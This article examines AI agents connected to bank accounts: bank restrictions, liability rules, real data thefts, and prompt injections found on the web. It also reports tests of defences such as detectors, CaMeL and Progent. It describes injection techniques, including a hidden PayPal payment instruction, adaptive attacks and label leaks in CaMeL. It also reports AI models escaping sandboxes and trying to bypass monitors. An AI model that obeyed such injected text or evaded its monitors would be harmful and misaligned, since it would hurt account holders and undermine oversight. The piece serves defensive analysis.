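| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits | Payment rules under discussion with agent providers |
| Citi | Sign-ins and transactions by outside agents | Limited read-only access through certain open-banking providers |
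| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents, according to unnamed sources | No details published |
| Schwab | Outside agents that sign in as clients | Connections it controls, including some trading, but no money transfers |

Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. It is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises, and it wants to prevent customers from being unable to trace money an agent has moved. EconoTimes reports that JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said credential-sharing services that let agents move money are insecure and that the bank blocks some of them.

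Schwab is stricter than Robinhood, which lets agents trade and make card purchases without the customer approving each one. Wurster said that a growing number of clients already trade through language models connected to Schwab. Schwab controls how these models sign in and does not let them move money. Its connection to Claude for Financial Advisors is read-only.

According to Mills, most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it. This access usually uses a data aggregator's token, so the bank can see which service is requesting data, what it may read and when the permission expires. If something looks wrong, the bank can cancel the token without locking the customer out.

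This solves much of the identification problem. It also prevents the agent from doing things a password would allow, such as adding a payee or changing the customer's contact details. But an agent that can send mail can still disclose a statement.

Cancelling a token does not erase what the agent has already read. Akoya argues that the bank would still have a record of what it shared and when, which it would not have if the agent had signed in as the customer.

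Many customers may not realise that they need to cancel a token. Akoya cites a 2021 survey by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, in which 78% of people who used financial apps did not know that an app could keep access to their data after they deleted the app. The survey predates consumer AI agents, but deleting an agent's app could also leave a token active.

### Security or protection from competition

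The banks have a commercial reason to restrict agents as well as a security one. An agent that can move money could keep a customer's spare cash wherever it earns the most interest. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, while some other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn $10 a year in the average checking account and at least $330 in one of the others.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Albu reports an estimate that paying 3% on those balances would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that widespread use of agents that move idle deposits could deprive banks of cheap funds for lending. The Financial Times also reported that US lenders had raised with regulators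 the prospect of agents moving these deposits.

But Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called this fear greatly exaggerated, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). He said that higher-rate accounts had long existed and that customers could already switch online in minutes. He was speaking on an earnings call, where he had reason to reassure investors. Many people who could switch never do, though, and an agent would save them the effort.

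In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, an essay in the newsletter Open Banker, Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, argues that agents threaten banks' direct contact with customers and their control of customer data. Hedges gives the example of someone who asks an AI service whether they can afford a mortgage, and so tells it what only a bank's relationship manager would once have learned. Hedges describes Akoya, and the banks' lobbying and lawsuits over open-banking rules, as defensive responses to the loss of data.

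This history is a reason to be wary when banks and their suppliers present controlled connections purely as a safety measure. Hedges does not see AI companies as neutral either, and says the agent "does not work for the consumer". If data moves from a bank to an AI provider, the customer may get a more useful service, but the AI provider may then control the data.

The two motives are hard to separate because a ban on transfers prevents both theft and the loss of deposits. JPMorgan is also building its own tool for moving spare cash, Smart Cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). This suggests the bank objects less to automatic transfers than to an outside company controlling them, which could reflect a security concern, a commercial one or both.

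A better test of a bank's motive would be whether it lets an outside agent prepare a transfer to a rival for the customer to approve in the bank's own app. Requiring that approval would prevent most unwanted payments while still letting customers move their deposits. A bank that refused to allow this even for agents it could reliably identify would find it harder to justify the refusal on security grounds.

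Sharing a password carries the same risks whether or not the bank profits from banning it. Banks' commercial motives matter more when judging limits on read-only tokens, because those limits could help a bank keep its customers while adding less security than a ban on password sharing.

### Who pays for an unwanted transfer

财联社 reports that Dimon warned customers that they must take responsibility for letting an outside agent into their account. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, gives his warning considerable support.

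The rule limits what customers lose through unauthorised transfers. If someone steals a card or password and the customer reports it within two business days of finding out, the customer is liable for at most $50. After that, the limit can rise to $500, and the customer can lose more by not reporting a transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it. However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission.

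The official commentary on Regulation E covers someone who exceeds the authority a customer gave them, such as a relative who borrows a card for groceries and buys a television. The customer is fully liable for that person's transactions until they notify the bank. If the same reasoning applies to agents, a customer who shared a password to have one bill paid could bear the loss when the agent pays the wrong company. Even after disconnecting the agent, the customer would remain liable until they notified the bank.

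The outcome changes if a criminal obtained the password by deception. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the means of access through fraud or robbery. A customer who typed a password into a false sign-in message, like the one Blue41 produced in Bunq's assistant, would therefore have a strong claim under the US rule. The bank could not refuse the claim by citing the customer's carelessness, since under the commentary negligence does not increase a customer's liability.

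Prompt injection falls between these cases. Suppose a customer gives an agent a password, and the agent follows instructions in a stranger's email to send the stranger $500. The customer shared the password with the agent's provider, not with the thief. The bank could argue that the exception applies because the agent made the transfer. The customer could reply that the thief made the transfer, using the agent as a tool, and that no one gave the thief the password.

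Regulation E does not clearly resolve this dispute. It defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court might treat the agent's provider as the person with access, or treat the agent as a tool of whoever gave the instruction. Albu reports that officials believe the law may need clarification on how customers authorise such systems and who is liable when something goes wrong.

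The customer might also have a claim against the agent's developer, although no single federal law divides losses among developers, the businesses that deploy agents and their users. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that AI laboratories should not receive immunity from liability, according to 财联社, but that is a policy position and does not entitle a customer to a refund. Akoya says banks can be liable for unauthorised transfers even when an outside app caused the problem, depending on the facts. Dimon's warning is therefore sound advice about sharing passwords, but too broad if taken to mean that the customer always pays.

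Regulation E generally excludes transfers made to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker, so a customer whose agent buys the wrong shares would have to rely on the broker's terms, securities law or a claim against the provider.

### Open-banking rules in the United States and Europe

The US open-banking rule might have given customers a more dependable alternative to sharing passwords. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued the rule, which covers how banks must provide that data to services customers choose. By August 2026 a federal court had barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule while the Bureau reconsidered it, according to Akoya.

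In practice, an agent's access to data depends heavily on agreements between banks, aggregators and AI companies. Akoya expects the underlying requirement for data access to remain whatever happens to the rule. Even if the Bureau brought back the 2024 version, that version would mainly govern access to data and would not determine who pays when an agent makes a wrong transfer.

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which the EU is replacing, already let customers use authorised companies to read their accounts or start payments. A bank can refuse such a company access only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use. An AI provider that uses a customer's password without the required authorisation does not get this protection.

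These rules also differ from Regulation E on liability. Liability depends on whether the customer consented to the payment, and there is no general exception for people to whom the customer gave a password. Customers normally bear at most £35 of an unauthorised payment in the UK, or €50 under PSD2, but they can bear the whole loss if they intentionally or through gross negligence failed to protect their credentials.

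A bank could argue that giving a password to an unapproved agent is gross negligence. The customer could answer that the agent was a well-known product that asked for the password as part of its normal setup. The rules do not mention AI agents, so the outcome would depend on the facts and on how a court or ombudsman interpreted the rules.

British banks are also preparing their own agents. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said they were working with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, ahead of trials with retail customers. A bank that supplies the agent cannot blame an outside company for signing in, but it could still disagree with the customer about whether they consented to a particular payment.

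### When the loss is data

Rules on unauthorised payments do not cover a data leak in which no money moves. If an agent emails a year of bank statements to a stranger, the bank has no transfer to reverse. The customer has to seek compensation under privacy and data-security law, which first requires working out who was responsible for the data.

In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial institutions to protect customers' information, and every state has a data breach notification law. Many of the state laws cover only listed kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, or account numbers combined with an access code. A record of someone's pharmacy purchases and missed loan payments could be more embarrassing than an account number but not be covered.

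The bank may also have released the statements properly, either to the customer's own login or to a service with a valid token. If the agent then discloses them, the AI provider may be responsible, but the bank's systems have not necessarily failed. The customer would need the provider's records to find out what the agent disclosed, because the bank's records end when the agent reads the data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart cover personal data more broadly, including ordinary transactions. A company responsible for the data must usually report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. People harmed by a violation of the rules can claim compensation. A leak alone does not prove a violation, since the company may have taken appropriate precautions.

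The GDPR generally doesn't apply to someone who runs OpenClaw for purely personal purposes. If the agent sends that person's own bank statements to a stranger, the only parties to hold responsible may be the thief and, in some cases, a supplier whose service failed.

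## Confirmed thefts, incident databases and surveys

Criminals have stolen data through AI products, in one case from hundreds of companies. In the best-documented cases, the thieves copied an agent's credentials or files or deceived its user, and none involved an injected instruction that made someone's agent send bank data to a thief. The table lists three such cases, followed by two card thefts in which the criminals used their own agents.

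| Case | Date | Known victims | What the thieves took | Role of the AI product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | August 2025 | 22 companies confirmed, more than 700 possible | Sales and support records, some email | Its access tokens opened the data |
| OpenClaw files | Reported in February 2026 | One person | A token, a private key, memory files | Its files were on an infected computer |
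| Cursor session | April 2026 | No published number | Passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets | It ran malware at the user's request |
| Card theft found by Gambit | July to September 2026 | At least 27 companies | More than 600,000 card records | The attacker's tool |
| Card theft found by SOCRadar | November 2026 | Eight organisations | 737,793 card numbers, other personal records | The attacker's tool |

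### Tokens stolen from a sales chatbot

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Its maker, Salesloft, held access tokens that let Drift connect to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025 thieves used stolen tokens to export data from many of those accounts.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat-intelligence group, says the theft ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves counted the records of each type and then exported them, including support cases and users' names, email addresses and phone numbers. They then searched the exports for passwords and for keys to other services.

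On 9 August the thieves also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the thieves could not reach other mailboxes at the same company.

The model played no part in the theft. Salesloft's explanation, reported by SecurityWeek, is that an intruder used the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and later got into the cloud system where Drift's tokens were stored. Salesloft said the cause was not a weakness in Drift itself. A chatbot that resisted every prompt injection would have lost the same data, as would an ordinary program with the same tokens. The case is strong evidence that keeping many customers' tokens in one place is dangerous, but it is not evidence about prompt injection.

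There is little doubt that the theft happened. The thieves deleted records of their searches, but Salesforce's logs survived, and Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified the affected organisations. The number of victims is less certain. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact, while CyberScoop writes that data was stolen from hundreds. Twenty-two is a minimum, since a company may keep a theft secret unless the law requires disclosure. None of these figures includes the people whose details were in the records.

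Salesloft's early statements about the theft were also too narrow. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft told customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention stolen tokens. The company also indicated at first that customers who did not use Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security lists Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the services involved.

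Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the theft began. As far as Google could tell, the thieves had already finished exporting the data.

### Malware and an agent's files

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, reported that an infostealer had copied one OpenClaw user's unencrypted credential files. An infostealer is malware that copies passwords and other secrets from a computer.

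The stolen files included a token for the agent's gateway, the part of OpenClaw that accepts its owner's commands, and a private key that identifies the owner's device. The thief also got the agent's memory files. Hudson Rock infers from the agent's instructions that these probably contain daily logs, private messages and calendar entries, but it doesn't describe the contents.

Hudson Rock published images of the stolen files, which are good evidence that the files left the computer, but does not report that anyone used them. According to The Hacker News (2026), a thief could use the token to connect to the agent remotely if the owner had left its port open to outsiders, or could pose as the owner's software in requests to the gateway. Closing the port would block only the remote connection.

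It is also unclear whether the thief was looking for an AI agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* interprets the case as a sign that criminals are hunting for AI agents' secrets. Hudson Rock says the malware searched for sensitive files in general and had no special component for OpenClaw. However, it gives OpenClaw's folder as an example of the folder names the search covered. Hudson Rock expects criminals to build such components, but it bases this forecast on one infection.

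The case closest to a theft through someone's own agent involved Cursor, a code editor with AI features. SecuriTricks' *AMOS Stealer delivered via Cursor AI agent session* (2026) summarises what the security firm Field Effect found on 23 April. The attacker persuaded the user to ask the agent, Claude Code, to download and run a script. The script installed an infostealer, which collected passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them out within two minutes. It also showed a fake system message asking for the user's Mac password.

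The attacker deceived the user, and the agent did what the user asked, so a safeguard against prompt injection would probably not have stopped the attack. Someone who ran the same script by hand would have lost the same data, but the agent made the attack harder to detect because coding agents download and run scripts all the time. The summary does not include how many people the malware reached or whether anyone emptied the wallets.

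Attackers can also offer a malicious add-on and wait for people to install it. Infosecurity Magazine reports hundreds of malicious cryptocurrency-trading add-ons for OpenClaw. The number of add-ons doesn't show how many people lost anything, because one popular add-on could do more damage than several hundred that nobody installed.

### Injected instructions on live websites

Criminals who want to steer other people's agents have to put instructions where the agents will read them. In April 2026, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten such prompt injections from public websites. Sewani works for Forcepoint, which sells protection against these attacks.

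One injection was hidden in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. It gave an AI agent a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the payment. Sewani takes this detail as a sign that the injection's author meant it for immediate use, but does not identify a victim, an agent that obeyed or a completed payment for any of the ten injections.

The PayPal injection proves little more than that someone wrote such an instruction. For it to work, an agent with access to a payment account would have to visit the page, its harness would have to pass on the comment along with the visible text, and the model would have to follow the instruction. The payment would then have to go through without the user or PayPal stopping it.

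Most of the other nine injections look less like theft. One contains instructions to write a poem about corn if the assistant cannot answer, and another contains instructions to give the word "cows" and credit the site's author. A request for a secret API key includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag". Hacking competitions use that word for the hidden text that players must find, so the page may be a puzzle. Only one other injection, a donation request with a payment link, is aimed at money. Forcepoint nevertheless calls all ten "working attacks" in later marketing text, which goes beyond what Sewani found.

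Two larger searches also found few attempts to steal data. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections, of which 13 were aimed at data. Nine targeted the system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions, and four targeted other secrets.

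Far more injections came from website owners who wanted to keep AI systems away. The largest group, 8,469 injections, was meant to make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers. More than 4,000 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to make bots reveal themselves.

The total depends heavily on whether one counts injections, affected pages or website owners. One instruction, which told the AI to send its user to a particular website, appeared 1,262 times on 359 pages of a single host. In the web crawl alone, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection, but agents do not visit pages at random, so this is not the chance that an agent reads one.

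Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey such instructions while summarising a page. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The models only wrote summaries and had no access to bank accounts, so these rates measure how often models follow instructions on a page, not how often they steal data.

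Google searched monthly copies of the public web, each with two to three billion pages, and found a small number of injections aimed at data theft. The example it published looks like a website author's experiment. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

All three searches began with known phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, so they would have missed injections worded differently, like those in the Bunq and EchoLeak attacks. They covered the public web but not private mailboxes or payment references. An attacker who wants one person's bank statements has more reason to email that person's agent than to leave an instruction on a website. The searches therefore show that crude data-theft injections were rare on public pages, but not how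 many people received a targeted one.

### Crimes committed with agents

In the two card thefts, the criminals used AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in companies' systems. The victims' own agents were not involved.

*AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a report that the security company Gambit published on 22 September. An attacker used three open-source agent programs to break into at least 27 companies, including a major US airline, and stole the card records from two of them. The attacker typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions, so a person was still directing the agents.

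The $25 in the headline is the average cost of only scanning a company for weaknesses. Gambit estimates that the whole campaign cost $12,000 to $18,000, or about $440 to $670 for each of the 27 companies. Gambit reconstructed the campaign from the attacker's server and checked break-ins on live websites. That is much better evidence of crime than a demonstration, although The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not verified it independently.

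SOCRadar, another security firm, found a similar theft that ran from 17 to 25 November. According to Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026), the card numbers came from three payment companies, and the criminals did not break into any bank. About 46% of the cards had expired. SOCRadar found security codes for 184,965 of the unexpired cards, but it checked only number formats and expiry dates, not whether the cards still worked. The criminals exploited familiar weaknesses, including poor database passwords and credentials left in public code.

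A cardholder who had never used an AI agent could have lost data in either theft, and disconnecting an agent would not have helped. Both thefts count as crimes committed with AI. Including them in a count of losses through customers' agents would wrongly add more than a million cards.

Some cases are harder to classify. HUMAN Security, which sells fraud detection, observed an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser try to add 11 credit cards to one shop account over two days. After six attempts to pay, it succeeded with loyalty points. The company thinks someone was using the agent to find out which cards worked. However, the shop's records might look much the same if an attacker had hijacked an honest customer's agent.

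### Incidents at AI companies

In September 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating incidents in which AI models took problematic steps, such as escaping a sandbox or trying to bypass a monitor. Some incidents happened in the real world and others in internal testing, including tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The total of tens of thousands includes failed attempts. Most of the incidents are unrelated to theft, and most are not known to have harmed anyone.

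A low rate of misbehavior can produce many incidents. Mills reports that AI companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents. For comparison, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in which it could not complete the task any other way.

Some incidents did expose users' data. Mills writes that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Apparently no one stole the images, but the leak still belongs in any record of data lost through AI agents. It does not help estimate the risk of linking an agent to a bank account, because it involved the company's own agents rather than ones that customers had connected to their accounts.

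### What incident databases count

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects news about AI failures. The monitor classifies an event as an incident if harm has occurred and as a hazard if harm is only possible. Each event gets one entry, and the entries show that events are easy to miscount.

The OECD entry on ZombieAgent, the attack on ChatGPT's memory and connected accounts, classifies it as an incident. It should have been classified as a hazard, because Radware describes only its own demonstrations. The model that wrote the entry may have misclassified the researchers' demonstrations as crimes.

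The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches*, also written by a model, combines exposed installations, researchers' demonstrations and reported credential thefts in a single incident. The entry states that researchers confirmed data breaches in several countries but does not name a victim or give a number.

Counting entries would give ZombieAgent and OpenClaw equal weight, although ZombieAgent has no known victims outside Radware's tests and the OpenClaw entry could stand for a handful of thefts or thousands. The number of entries could also rise because journalists were writing more about AI agents, even if thefts had not increased. The monitor is still useful for finding cases, provided that the reader then looks for the report by whoever investigated the event. The OECD warns that the information does not represent its official views.

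### A survey of firms

Surveys can reveal losses that firms have not made public. SailPoint, which sells software for controlling who can access a firm's systems, reported in 2025 that 23% of firms said their agents had been tricked into revealing credentials. If that many firms had lost credentials to criminals in this way, the known cases would be a tiny fraction of the total.

But the wording covers much more than theft. A firm could truthfully answer yes if its own security staff had persuaded an agent to print a test password, or if an employee, but no outsider, had seen a password in a chat window. To measure exfiltration, a survey would need questions about who received the credential, whether it worked and whether anyone used it.

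The choice of respondents matters more than the size of the sample. If a survey drew 350 firms at random, the margin of error on a 23% result would be about 4.4 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for firms with bad experiences being more willing to take part, or for employees who answer for a whole company without knowing what its agents have done. An employee who has never checked the logs might unknowingly deny a real leak.

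SailPoint benefits if firms worry about agents' access to credentials, and it could choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. The 23% may still be accurate, but it is best read as a sign that many security staff believe they have seen this problem.

The percentage is also a share of firms, not agents, so a firm with one leak among 1,000 agents counts the same as a firm whose only agent leaked. It does not apply to private customers, who use different products and have no security department to notice a leak.

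### Why nobody can calculate a rate

To estimate how often thieves take data through agents, one would need to know how many agents were in use and how many thefts had gone unreported. The number of reported thefts is roughly

reported thefts = agents in use × theft rate × share of thefts noticed and reported

The same ten reports of theft could fit rates that differ by a factor of 1,000, depending on how many agents are connected and what share of thefts is reported. As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten customers in a year reported that a thief had taken bank data through their agents. With one million connected agents, the rate would be one theft per 100,000 agents if every theft were reported, and one per 1,000 if victims noticed and reported only 1% of thefts. With ten million agents, the rates would be one per million and one per 10,000.

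People probably notice only a small share of thefts, since banks cannot see what agents send out. Even a victim who later suffers fraud may not connect it with an agent that read a particular email months earlier.

The Salesloft breach comes closest to allowing a theft rate to be calculated. The company says it has more than 5,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security, so the 700 potentially affected organisations would be up to 14% of them. But not every Salesloft customer used Drift. The percentage also covers only customers of a company that had already been breached, so applying it to all AI integrations would overstate the rate of theft.

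The number of known victims also depends on the definition of an agent. The known victims include hundreds of organisations if a website chatbot with access to sales records counts as an agent. A definition limited to assistants that plan and act for one person would exclude nearly all of them.

AI providers and data aggregators could supply much of the missing data. They know how many accounts customers have connected and for how long, and their logs could show whether agents sent data to unexpected recipients. They would also have to publish how many logs they checked, because a company that checked few or none could report no thefts even if some had occurred.

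Even with such data, proving that thefts are rare would take a large study. Investigators who find no thefts among n agents in a year can be 95% confident that the annual rate is below about 3/n, if thefts are independent. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to follow about 30,000 agents for a year and be sure of detecting every theft.

However, thefts are often not independent. Drift's customers lost data within the same few days because one company held all their tokens. A study of 30,000 people who used the same provider could find no thefts for years and then thousands in a week, so a study would have to cover many providers to give a useful estimate of the risk of a single large breach.

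## How well protections have worked in tests

Experiments can measure how much a protection lowers the attack success rate and how many of the user's own tasks the agent still completes. Nobody can say how many actual thefts a protection has prevented, because nobody knows how often thieves take data through agents.

### Filters and prompts

The simplest protections need no redesign of the agent. Alizadeh and colleagues tried four of them on GPT-4o in the simulated bank:

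- Delimiters mark off everything a tool returns, and the model has instructions to ignore any commands inside the marks.
- Repetition gives the model the user's request again after every tool call.
- A detector, which is a small separate model, scans what each tool returns and stops the agent if it finds an injection.
- A tool filter makes the model choose the tools it needs before it starts and removes the rest.

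| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 16 tasks | Attacks that succeeded, 48 tasks | Tasks completed without an attack, 16 tasks | Tasks completed without an attack, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 11.4% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Delimiters | 7.0% | 10.3% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| Repetition | 0% | 7.3% | 25.0% | 79.1% |
| Detector | 0% | 1.5% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |

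Repetition and the detector stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but no defence stopped every attack on all 48. Zero successful attacks in 64 test cases is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 4.6%. The detector's later rate of 1.5% is within that range, but repetition's 7.3% is above it, so repetition's early result probably depended on the choice of tasks.

The detector made the agent much less useful. It ends the task whenever it raises an alarm, so a false alarm over an ordinary bill leaves the bill unpaid. The paper's text describes the detector as the only defence that did not reduce usefulness on the 16 tasks, but its table shows a drop by half. The 25% completion rate for repetition also looks doubtful. That rate means the agent completed four of the 16 original tasks. Even with all 32 new tasks completed, four would bring the total to only 75% of the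 larger set of 48, not the reported 79.1%, so the agent must have completed more of the original tasks the second time.

The tool filter did best on the larger set, with no loss of usefulness. It probably helped because few of the banking tasks need the email tool that the attacker relied on. If a customer asks the agent to email a statement to an accountant, the filter would have to leave that tool available, and the attacker could still use it to send data out.

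An agent that does nothing can also get a perfect security score. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) tested a prompt that warned the model about outside instructions, combined with a filter for words such as "transfer". No attack succeeded, but neither did any of the 20 legitimate requests. The word filter alone let those requests through, along with 20% of the attacks. An attacker who could reword each attempt got past the filter in 83% of cases within seven rounds.

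### Attackers who adapt

Defences score worse against attackers who can learn from failed attempts than against fixed attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) had a 100% success rate against a combination of two methods that teach models to tell instructions from data, and got past 12 other defences with similar ease.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, and every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that prevented every leak, over 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it. However, the attacker was trying to extract secrets that the researchers had planted, and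 code can search for a known secret far more easily than for someone's spending habits. A filter on answers would also miss data that the agent sends out in a web request.

Current models resist attacks better, but attackers still succeed more often when they can keep trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% when the attacker had the largest budget. A bank might notice 150 strange messages to one customer, but an attacker could test attacks on a private copy of the same agent and send the customer only the one that worked.

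### A bank request in CaMeL

Fixed rules do not depend on the model recognising an attack. CaMeL, the design presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps the model that plans the work away from text that strangers may have written. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay the December bill, which is saved as a text file:

1. The planning model reads the request and the list of tools, but not the file.
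2. It writes a short program that opens the file, finds the payee's account number and the amount, and sends the payment.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the file and labels the contents as untrusted.
4. A second, quarantined model reads the file and returns the account number and the amount. It has no tools, and both values keep the untrusted label.
5. Before the payment goes out, the interpreter checks the bank's policy. The policy requires a trusted account number, so the interpreter refuses.

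If a bill contains an attacker's instruction to email the customer's balance, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that sends email. If the attacker has instead changed the account number on the bill, the quarantined model returns the false number, and only the policy check prevents the payment. The check also blocks payment of genuine bills unless the customer confirms the account number.

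Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in AgentDojo's bank and compared it with Randori, an agent they built in their own programming language. Randori's planning model can mark certain outside data as trusted, but only before it reads any of the data.

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Attacks that succeeded, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
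| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Separating the two models seems to stop most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the program for the user's request would never contain. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The comparison includes no undefended agent, so part of the resistance may come from the models themselves.

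Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user told the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false demand. The agent had declared the file trusted, so the labels did not block the attack. Randori blocked it when the agent could not declare files trusted, but with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, this restriction reduced the share of completed tasks from 75.0% to 62.5%.

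These designs also use more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts them to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and measures the increase in tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. A CaMeL-style design added 1.88 tokens for every token the undefended agent used. A design based on Fides, the system Costa and colleagues built, added 29.6. Fake cookie banners and altered pixels could still mislead the agents, because agents that work from screenshots have to trust what the screen appears to show.

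### Leaks that CaMeL leaves open

Garby and colleagues found ways for private data to lose their label in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program begins with a public note that reads "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the balance is below a threshold. CaMeL labels only the changes a program makes, so if the balance is high, the note stays public even though it reveals that the balance is not below the threshold. Untrusted text also loses its label when a program inserts it into longer text. The retry loop described earlier is another gap.

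To exploit these gaps, an attacker would usually have to influence the program. CaMeL makes this hard, but it remains possible because error messages from a failed attempt can affect the next one. CaMeL censors those messages, but there is no proof that this is enough. None of the gaps led to a successful attack in the benchmark while the policy checks were on.

CaMeL has less control over what the customer reads, because the quarantined model can still write a misleading summary. A phishing message like the one in Bunq's assistant might get through. CaMeL also relies on the planning model being trustworthy, so its results do not cover a model that someone altered before the customer installed it.

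### Permissions for each tool call

A less drastic approach keeps the ordinary agent and checks every tool call against a list of permissions. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the list from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. If the user asks the agent to pay the rent, the list might allow it only to read recent transactions and pay the landlord's account.

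Some tasks turn out to need permissions that the current list doesn't include. The language model can then propose a new list, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new list allows anything that the old one did not. Progent applies a stricter list automatically but requires approval for a looser one. An email containing injected instructions may cause the model to propose allowing a payment to a stranger, but the solver will still detect that this is a new permission.

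Across AgentDojo's four environments, Progent reduced the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful. In this test, the researchers approved every looser list automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the lists, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

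*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent checks only tool calls, so it misses attacks that work through the agent's written answer. The Bunq demonstration was such an attack. The paper also warns that a model misled by an injection could loosen the permissions. Progent's approval step addresses this risk as long as someone reads the request.

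The lists can also allow more than they appear to. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the agent may send Slack messages only to Alice, but the messages can contain any text, so the list would not prevent the agent from oversharing with her.

### Information-flow control with fewer interruptions

Researchers at Microsoft tested whether labels can reduce how often an agent has to ask its user for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by Kolluri and others, presents an agent called Prudentia, which receives the labels and rules and can take them into account when planning. Earlier designs enforced the rules without giving them to the planning model.

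With o3-mini, an older model, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Fides needed about 19 and Prudentia about 17. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent could complete 24.3% of the tasks, Fides 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

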